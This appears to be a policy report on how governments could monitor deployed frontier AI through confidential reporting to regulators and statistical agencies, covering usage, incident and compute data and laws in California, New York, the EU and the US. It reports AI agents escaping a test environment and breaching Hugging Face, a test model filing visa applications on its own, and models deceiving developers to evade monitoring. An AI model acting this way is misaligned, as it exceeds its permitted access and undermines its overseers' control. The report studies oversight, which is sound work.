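# Confidential data infrastructure for government monitoring of frontier AI deployment

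## What governments want to know about deployed AI, and who holds the data

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. After a developer releases a model, other companies build it into their products, and people use it for work that the developer may never have tested. Many now run it as an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Post-deployment monitoring means gathering facts about how much people use these systems and for what, what harms result, and how much computing power the systems use. Private companies hold most of these facts in their records, but no single company has all of them. The records also contain private conversations, commercial plans and details that would help an attacker. A confidential data infrastructure is the set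 of rules, institutions and computer systems through which a government could learn from such records without exposing them.

Outsiders currently learn little, even after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. The breach also did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour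 outside an evaluation.

Governments know little about ordinary use either. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called this the "use case information gap". In one of its examples, researchers found that chatbots gave people wrong registration rules and polling places, and Google then stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. Outsiders could not tell whether this did more to stop misinformation or to keep voters uninformed, because they had no figures on how many people were asking such questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes data on where and how companies deploy models as limited. Analysts often reconstruct this information from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries.

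### Usage, incident and compute data

Who holds a record depends on how a model reaches its users. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it on servers, and the application maker that builds the product people see. For instance, Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo, the language-learning company, built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4. With ChatGPT, OpenAI fills all three roles, though it may rent the servers. A "deployer" is any organisation that uses a model in its own product or work, such as Duolingo or a bank whose staff draft letters with Claude.

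Usage data range from totals to single conversations. The least detailed figure is the volume of inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. The host can count this on its own servers and can often split it by region or by the customer's industry. The application maker usually knows better what the requests are for (screening CVs, say, or something close to therapy) and how often the model uses tools such as a web browser. A split by industry reveals nothing about anyone's private life, but Stein and colleagues point out that it could show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Conversations can expose private details because they contain whatever people typed, and Nicholas adds that rivals could use a model's answers to build a cheap copy of it.

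Analysts can also learn less from conversations than one might expect. In Nicholas's example, a request for an email demanding an overdue payment could come from a fraudster or from someone with an awkward debt to collect. Metadata, such as the time of a conversation, the model version and whether the model refused, leaves out the user's words but provides even less context. And for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, there may be no central record, because companies and individuals can run them on their own machines.

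Incident data are more scattered. Incident reports describe harm, near misses or unauthorised behaviour by AI systems. Related figures are the number of requests a developer's safeguards decline and the number of accounts the developer closes for misuse. A hospital or an employer may be the first to notice harm, while the developer sees the misuse that its filters catch. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems slipping from human control. It predicts that the most revealing traces will be in cloud logs, billing records and internal telemetry, all of which are privately held. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to retain the automatic logs they control and, after a serious incident, to notify the system's provider before the authorities.

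Exposing incident data mainly harms security, because a detailed account of a successful misuse can teach others to repeat it. Stein and colleagues also warn that a developer that must disclose how much misuse it detects has a reason to detect less. Volunteers and international bodies run public collections of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, but nobody has to contribute to them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the collections do not work together.

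Compute data are records of the chips, data centers and processing used to train or run models. They include the number of AI chips a customer requests, the network traffic between servers, and the power the servers draw over time, which may help distinguish training from inference. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers already record the number of chips to set up a customer's machines, and some also record network traffic. Cloud providers are important sources of compute data because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes, most AI development takes place on rented chips, and outside China a few providers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) own most of the data centers large enough to train big models. The provider can see how heavily a developer uses the chips, and the developer also knows what they are used for.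 Both prefer to keep this information confidential. A rival that tracked a developer's monthly chip use might guess when the developer's next model was coming and roughly how large it would be.

Existing compute rules cover only a small part of this. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither this threshold nor its American and British counterparts attached any duty to inference, even though a model can gain capability after training by producing many candidate answers or reasoning at greater length. Ansari argues that, with enough computation during inference, a capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training may take only 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers also report the training figures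 themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking them.

### Why the data are worth more when linked

Estimating how often AI use leads to harm requires both incident counts and usage data. Stein and colleagues argue for what they call interconnected monitoring, which links different kinds of information with one another and then links the result to a specific remedy. If usage data show that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, a regulator who learns of discrimination at one employer knows that others may have the same problem and which systems to examine. Comparing regional usage with wages or employment could also help researchers estimate economic effects that no developer can observe.

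The evidence is by analogy with other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-wide monitoring of medicines with individual doctors' observations, and can then order a new warning label or take a drug off the market. Incident reporting in hospitals works best where a report leads to a standard corrective action. Accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Stein and colleagues claim only that such monitoring has been "at least partly effective". Still, these examples support the second half of their argument, that joined records help most when somebody has the power to act on them, at least as well as they support the first.

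Their categories differ slightly from usage, incident and compute data. They split usage into the adoption of models by companies and industries and what happens inside an application, and they count inference volume as usage data. Compute is worth treating separately because, when a developer rents its servers, the compute records and usage figures come from different companies, so a regulator can check one against the other. The check is weaker when the developer owns the data center.

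### What developers themselves cannot see

For many business customers, a developer cannot look up what its model did. Under zero data retention, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it, the developer keeps neither the customer's prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement, mainly for customers whose own software calls the model. In mid-2026 this arrangement excluded the Claude for Work and Claude Max plans unless a contract provided otherwise, and Anthropic still kept files uploaded through one feature until the customer deleted them.

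As models grew more capable, this became a safety problem because in some attacks, each request looks harmless on its own. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for the company's most capable models, on every platform that offered them. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found those terms hard to accept.

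On September 1 Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. Any alert goes to the customer, whose staff investigate it, and no Anthropic employee has to review it.

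Anthropic's monitoring system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all data stays in its environment. OpenAI previewed a comparable system in August that shows its staff only the category and severity of an alert.

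These arrangements protect customers but make a regulator's task harder. The conversations behind an incident at a bank may exist only in the bank's own cloud account, so an investigator has to approach the bank. Relevant records are then held by thousands of companies instead of a handful. Statistics that a developer compiles from the conversations it can read will also over-represent consumers, whose chats Anthropic was retaining all along, relative to the hospitals, law firms and banks where a failure might matter most.

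### An industry of five developers

This invented example illustrates the regulator's position. Developers A to E supply all the AI agents in one industry. They report the first three columns of figures, and the last two are calculated from those by division.

| Developer | Agent use (million hours) | Incidents | Compute (units) | Incidents per million hours | Compute per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
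| A | 60 | 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 2 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 50 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 20 | 0.30 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 15 | 210 | 0.15 | 2.1 |

A regulator would want to know how large the industry's use is and how much it depends on one supplier, which here provides 60% of the hours. It would also want to know which developers' agents cause incidents. A has the most incidents but the lowest rate of the four developers that had any, and C's rate is three times A's. C's agents may be less safe, its customers may do riskier work, or C may report more honestly. The difference could also be due to chance. At the industry's average rate, C would expect 1.5 incidents and would have three or more about one time in five. Only the incident reports could show which explanation is right.

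E reports 1 million hours of use, but at the other four developers' ratio of usage to compute, its 12 units of compute would support 6 million. A regulator who saw only the usage column would not notice this gap. E may be training a new model, serving customers in another industry, or leaving most of its usage out of its report.

Each developer's row, like the reports and logs behind it, is microdata, meaning records about single people, companies or events. The bottom row consists of aggregates, which are totals, shares or averages over many records. Re-identification means working out which person or company a record or statistic describes after the names have been removed. Deleting the letters from the table would do little to protect A, since everyone in the industry knows which developer is biggest. Aggregates can also reveal information about a single developer. For example, B can subtract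 its own 25 million hours from the published total and learn that A supplies at most 75 million. Some of the rows may contain trade secrets, which the law defines roughly as information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. E's compute figure might well qualify if it reveals a model that E has not announced.

Proposals for answering a regulator's questions differ mainly in who holds the records. Developers could send them to the regulator in confidential reports, as some laws already require for serious incidents. A statistical agency could hold them, with a duty to use them only to describe groups, and let approved researchers work on them in research data centers, which are controlled sites or remote systems that release only checked results. Developers could also keep the records and publish aggregates themselves,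 perhaps with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one contributor. Another design leaves the records with whichever company has them, sends the questions there, and returns only the answers. Some critics want governments to collect much less, because sensitive records can leak and whoever holds them may be tempted to find new uses for them. Others want companies to publish far more. They can cite Stein and colleagues, who observed that commercial interests and public safety sometimes conflicted where governments promised full confidentiality for the monitoring of products already on the market.

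## The case for confidential reports to a regulator

A government can learn what companies know by requiring them to report it. The law specifies which companies must report, what they must send and by when, and which authority will receive the reports and keep them confidential. Drug makers in the US and chemical suppliers in Europe have long had to file similar reports. California has required such reports from frontier AI developers since January 2026, and New York will from January 1, 2027.

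### Why a duty, and why a confidential one

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) observed that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to tell them. A developer with something to hide has the least reason to disclose it. In the invented industry of five developers, C had the highest incident rate, perhaps only because it reported more honestly. If reporting is optional, C can improve its figures by no longer reporting. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives one reason for making reporting compulsory: the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

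Companies share some information by choice. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrow and could not establish how members used it.

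Voluntary reports are most likely to omit what a company does with its own models before release, because customers don't see that work. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking to test what the agents could do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the same reasoning to automated AI research. Companies hold the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, and they have an incentive to keep it private.

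A regulator can also act on a report. If the report names the developer and the model, an official can contact the developer that day, which would be impossible with an anonymous statistic published a year later. But the laws passed so far give regulators little of the power this argument assumes. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other authorities, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law. The statute doesn't give either of them the power to order a dangerous model off the market. Under a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an incident report could lead to an examination of the developer, and senior federal officials could halt a model's development or recall the model. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

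The argument for confidentiality is that companies will disclose more if fewer people can see it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine what developers might disclose about the models they use internally and the risks of disclosing each item. Revealing the share of computing power used for internal work could alert competitors to a training run well before release. A description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a model pursuing its own goals, evade them. They recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators and other trusted parties. California's legislators took a similar approach while drafting SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required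 confidential summaries instead.

Confidentiality protects a developer from rivals, attackers and the press, but not from the regulator who reads the report. Charnock and colleagues concede that officials may object to what they find. In California, an honest incident report could show that a large developer had failed to follow its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for that. Without a rule that addresses this problem, a company willing to be frank about its trade secrets still has no reason to be frank about its failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, protection for a company that corrects its own errors in good faith, and no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

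### California and New York

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven choices that any reporting law must make, including who reports to whom, which incidents count, how much harm must have occurred and how the authority enforces the duty to report. California, New York and the European Union have made these choices differently for incidents involving the most capable models.

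| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same | Developers of models that pose systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
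| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

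- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves this term for single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
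- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If a frontier model's weights were stolen, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The chapter of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers defines incidents more broadly, and also includes a theft of weights that damages property.

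An incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal that takes confidential reports from developers and members of the public. Under either state's law, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

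Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send a summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York the state must agree to it. The fines in the table apply only to these large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't. Amendments cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the analysis for the California Legislature.

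New York's law originally differed more from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and public transparency reports. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours from when they have enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait for their own investigations to finish. The Act also lets the state office add reporting requirements by regulation, for instance on what a developer learns after an incident.

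Large developers must register in New York as well, with an office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). The office opened its portal on November 10, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a DIGIT spokesperson would not say how the state would pursue companies that do not register. Companies must file a statement of their names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and renew it at least every two years. Registered companies share the cost of running the scheme. A company that does not file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is little to a business with revenue above $500 million. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will begin enforcing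 a similar law in 2027, which also requires independent audits.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI system that screened CVs discriminated unlawfully against some applicants, that could be a serious incident in Europe but would not be one in California.

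The EU AI Act requires two sets of companies to report. The first, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, must keep track of serious incidents and send relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice for these developers allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt, so for developers that sign it, the code closes the gap in the American definition.

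The code also comes closer than either state law to collecting usage data. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that developers describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development and oversight of other models, but point out that the code does not specify what the description should contain.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must also report separately to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They generally have 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for the most serious disruptions. A deployer's notice to its provider, described in *The Law of Stop*, should trigger this report. The Act originally applied its high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. A revision the Commission proposed in November 2025 set later limits of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August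 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### US federal policy since 2023

The federal government required AI companies to report to it before any state did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. When the administration began to implement these requirements in January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not have to meet a common standard. President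 Trump ended the reporting duty when he revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Its successor, Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The following month, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a bill, S. 5061, that would make access compulsory. According to King & Spalding's legal analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency a working copy of each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. After a seven-day warning, a developer that refused would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. The agency could advise on security threats but could not block the release. The bill would also create a public registry of frontier models. The agency could learn a good deal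 about a model's capabilities from 21 days' access, but nothing about how customers later use it.

A companion bill, S. 5054, would require any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it ran AI, to report its electricity and water use, backup generation and power contracts each year to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies would publish the reports, and the bill would void any conflicting confidentiality clause. Knowingly failing to comply could bring penalties of up to $100,000 a day. The electricity figures would help a regulator estimate how much computing a site could support, but they would not show which developer rented the chips or whether it was training a model or serving customers. King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

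*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an October 9 Axios report that Anthropic had told the State Department about a model it was testing. The model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August, and the department processed none of them. A White House task force responded that all AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. On the facts reported, the visa applications would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, because nobody was hurt. The federal demand therefore covers incidents that the state laws miss, but the task force named no penalties and no means of enforcement.

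The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require more regular reports from fewer companies. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model at the 10<sup>26</sup> level and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would report every quarter on how far AI has automated its research, and within four business days of discovering a material change. This timetable is modelled on the filings that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would be based on figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person reviewed. A developer's own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours AI had replaced, would only supplement them. The reports would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation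 and oversight. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly, though the blueprint does not define "promptly" in hours.

### Whether the reports can be compared

A regulator will want to compare reports from different developers, but the case for confidential reports is weakest here because developers may count incidents differently. Suppose a single fault in developer C's agent caused losses at three of its customers. C counted each affected customer as an incident, so it reported three incidents over 10 million hours of use, or 0.30 per million hours. If it had counted faults instead, it would have reported one incident and a rate of 0.10, the same as A's, even though its agent would have been no safer.

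Because California and New York share a definition and the same four items, a developer can describe an incident to both in nearly the same words. But an analyst who wants totals must still read and classify each plain statement. Adding European reports would bring in kinds of harm that the states leave out. The quarterly summaries are even harder to compare, since neither state specifies what they must contain. Even the detailed list of disclosures from Charnock and colleagues allows answers that are hard to compare. It includes the proportion of a developer's internal computing that goes to the models it uses for its most sensitive work, which the developer can measure in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). A large model needs far more operations per token than a small one, so the same month's work could yield quite different percentages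 depending on the unit.

Defenders of reporting reply that common forms and shared definitions would solve the problem. McKernon and colleagues propose a national registry of models, compatible with international standards, and developers would check or update their entries twice a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set the broad categories and a regulator to write the measurement rules, so that the rules can change as AI development does. The state laws already allow for a single federal form. Under both, a developer may follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead, once the state has designated it as equivalent or stricter, although New York would still require copies.

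The reply is convincing for incidents. A regulator can rule that one fault counts once, however many customers it affects, and can require developers to report the number of customers separately. Getting the right questions onto the form is harder. The state laws cover catastrophic events, and the filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes cover automated research. The registry's fields include a model's size, its training compute and the developer's methods of monitoring it after release, but not how much the model is used. Even if every developer completed all of these forms in identical units, a regulator would lack the hours of use it needs to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

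## The case for a statistical agency and research data centers

Developers could report the missing data on hours of use to a statistical agency that has no power over them, such as the US Census Bureau. The law forbids the agency to use a company's answers against that company. The agency would publish figures for industries and regions, and approved outsiders could study the underlying records in a research data center, which is different from the data centers that house AI chips.

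### Why companies might tell a statistician more

In January 2025 the American Economic Association brought together 40 economists and other experts to discuss how to measure AI's effects. Its summary, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that negotiations for a company's data are long and sometimes collapse at the last stage. People in boardrooms decide whether to share the data, and they want "iron-clad assurances" that nobody will identify the firm, break into its data or take its intellectual property. They also fear that someone will trace a finding back to the firm and compare the finding with the firm's financial reports. One suggestion was a secure research center that would hold many firms' data under fixed rules, so that more than one team could study the same company.

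Relying on voluntary data also distorts the results. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI withhold their data while others share theirs, published research will understate how many jobs AI displaces. A statistical agency can often make responses mandatory, as the Census Bureau does for its economic census. Its promise not to punish companies for what they report also gives them less reason to slant their answers.

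Statistical agencies have long held business secrets. The Census Bureau keeps files on the activities of individual firms and workplaces, and it receives tax records from the Internal Revenue Service. It has also asked businesses about AI since 2018. In 2021, 4.8% of US businesses reported using AI, compared with 44.2% of those with at least 25,000 employees. By December 2025, about 18% of firms in a more frequent Census survey had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*.

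These surveys count users but don't measure how much they use AI. Brookings proposes to fill the gap with figures from AI providers, which already meter the tokens or queries their models process. The providers would convert these figures into a common unit, add them up by industry and region, and report the totals under confidentiality rules like the Census Bureau's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the measurement standards. A regulator could then compare the number of incidents in an industry with the amount of AI use there.

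It is harder to say how much more fully companies answer when promised confidentiality. The Census Bureau's manual for outside researchers, *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), predicts that publishing confidential records, even by accident, "would most likely reduce cooperation", but this is a judgment from experience and doesn't measure the effect. A promise of confidentiality is also not always enough. American farmers' answers to official surveys are confidential too, yet *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 38% responded to the March 2026 survey of planting plans, down from 44% a year earlier. The chair of the board responsible for the estimates attributed this to a growing lack of trust.

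### Title 13 and CIPSEA

Two federal laws make the promise binding. One is Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau. Section 9, quoted in the Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), bars officials from using the information "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied" and from publishing anything that identifies a particular person or establishment. The Bureau treats even the fact that a company appears in its data as confidential.

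The second law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), covers information that federal agencies collect under a pledge to use it only for statistics. Congress passed it in 2002 and re-enacted it in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. CIPSEA defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. It rules out regulatory, law-enforcement and other uses that affect the rights or benefits of an identifiable respondent. An agency can disclose an identifiable record for such a use only with the respondent's informed consent, so it could show a developer's answers to a regulator only if the developer agreed.

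Outsiders can work with Census records only after the Bureau grants them Special Sworn Status. The Bureau may swear in people whose expertise helps its own projects, staff of organisations that work for it or supply it with data, and people whom federal law requires to audit or investigate it. Nobody has a right to the status. Those who receive it must keep confidential information secret for life, and they face the same penalties as employees for disclosing it: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. CIPSEA sets the same maximum penalties and lets statistical agencies appoint outside agents who agree in writing to its terms.

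Title 13 bars anyone from using a company's retained copy of its census report as evidence in a lawsuit or administrative case without the company's consent. This protection does not cover the company's logs, so an investigator with the right powers could still demand the usage records from which a developer compiled its report.

### A research project, step by step

Suppose an economist wants to know whether businesses that adopted AI early have slowed their hiring. The Census Bureau already holds survey answers about AI and detailed records of US employers, and researchers can match the two in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center.

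The economist first sends the center's administrator an overview of two or three pages, then submits a full application through a portal that 16 federal statistical agencies and units share. In it, the economist lists each dataset and the years needed, explains why public data would not suffice, and describes the statistical methods. Applicants must also promise at least one of thirteen kinds of benefit to the Bureau's own programs, such as a test of how well a survey question measures AI use. The Bureau rejects projects with a commercial, regulatory or enforcement purpose, and expects applicants not to make specific policy recommendations.

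At least two subject experts review the proposal, and other staff check its legal basis, whether the data are available, and the risk that results will expose someone. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, revised in June 2026, allows at most twelve weeks for these steps. If the project uses another agency's records, that agency may add its own review.

Once the Bureau approves the project, the economist can apply for sworn status. Investigators take fingerprints, examine past addresses, jobs and foreign travel, and hold an interview. Applicants should allow at least three to four months. They don't have to be citizens, but they must have lived in the US for 36 of the past 60 months and be affiliated with an American institution. Researchers at a foreign AI safety institute could not log in from abroad.

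Inside the center, the economist works at a terminal connected to Census servers. The terminal has common statistical software but no hard drive or internet access. The economist may not bring in a laptop or memory stick, take out handwritten notes, or discuss unreleased results outside the center, even with colleagues on the same project. Some experienced researchers can work remotely, but not on projects that use tax data.

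Every result then needs clearance before it leaves. The administrator reviews it first, then a disclosure officer. For business data, each estimate must draw on a minimum number of firms and workplaces, and a few large ones must not account for too much of the total. The Bureau keeps some of the exact thresholds secret because they could help someone infer a company's figures. It prefers estimates from statistical models to large tables, and tracks everything a project has released so that a researcher cannot get a risky table out in pieces. Clearance usually takes about six weeks, but is faster when a researcher asks only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

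If the economist applied at the start of January and each step took the time the Bureau suggests, analysis could begin in late June or July. Even if the analysis took only a month, no figures could be published before September, and projects typically run 36 to 60 months. This delay is tolerable for a study of employment, but an AI developer may have replaced the model being studied before the first result comes out.

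The clearance rules could also allow a research data center to release much more about the companies that use AI than about the companies that make it. A figure for hospitals' use of AI would probably pass if the agency had gathered it from several hundred hospitals. It might fail if the agency had gathered it from the invented industry's five developers, because A supplies 60% of the hours. The Census Bureau's guide lists markets dominated by a few firms among the disclosure problems that applicants should discuss in advance.

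### The five safes

Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the "five safes", a simple way to judge this kind of access. Many other countries' agencies have adopted it, and the American centers apply controls of all five kinds.

| Test | Question | In a US research data center |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A statistical purpose and a benefit to the Bureau |
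| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Background check, oath and criminal penalties |
| Safe data | How much could the records themselves reveal? | No personal names or Social Security numbers, and only the datasets the project needs |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent misuse? | Terminals without internet or storage |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Official review of everything that leaves |

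An agency applies the tests together, so strict control of the people and the setting can make up for detailed data. Data on frontier developers would need that control, because readers could still identify the companies in a five-row table after their names were deleted. An agency could blur the figures or replace them with synthetic data, but researchers would need the real figures for some questions, and safety would then depend on the other four tests.

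### Capacity in 2026

The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page listed 37 sites in February 2026, up from 33 in 2023. Universities and Federal Reserve Banks provide the rooms and reimburse the Bureau for an on-site administrator, according to *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (America's DataHub, 2023). Most users at the time came from large research universities that hosted a center or were close to one, which left out many state and local officials, non-profits and smaller colleges. The Bureau has counted more than 600 projects under way or completed, but that figure appears to be several years old.

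The host institutions cover only part of the cost, and the federal contribution has shrunk. Pierson and colleagues found that the Census Bureau's staff fell 19%, from 13,232 in fiscal year 2024 to 10,683 in July 2026. The Bureau resumed hiring this spring, but it has had no permanent director since early 2025. Its total budget rose in 2026, mostly to prepare for the 2030 census, but the account that pays for its regular surveys fell by 3% before adjusting for inflation. The White House has asked Congress to cut that account by a further 9% in 2027.

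SSRS's *Voices from the Data Community* reports that 93% of 521 federal statistics users surveyed in February and March 2026 said that changes to the statistical system had affected their work. Some said that approvals for restricted data, which used to take days, now took months. An AI usage program would add a technically difficult new data collection to the work of an agency whose staff has shrunk by a fifth.

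The permitted methods for protecting results have also changed. In June the Department of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to stop adding random noise to their statistics. The agencies may still use broader categories and, as a last resort, withhold figures. Four months earlier, the handbook had said that results for thinly populated areas would often need added noise.

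The United States has spent several years preparing a larger institution, the National Secure Data Service (NSDS), which would help researchers find, link and analyse confidential records from different agencies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created a demonstration project for the service. The National Science Foundation's statistical centre runs the project, partly through contracts with outside groups. Its pilots include a study of how to widen access to the research data centers. *Project Awards*, from America's DataHub, also lists a prototype toolkit, due in April 2026, for checking data quality in "a future NSDS".

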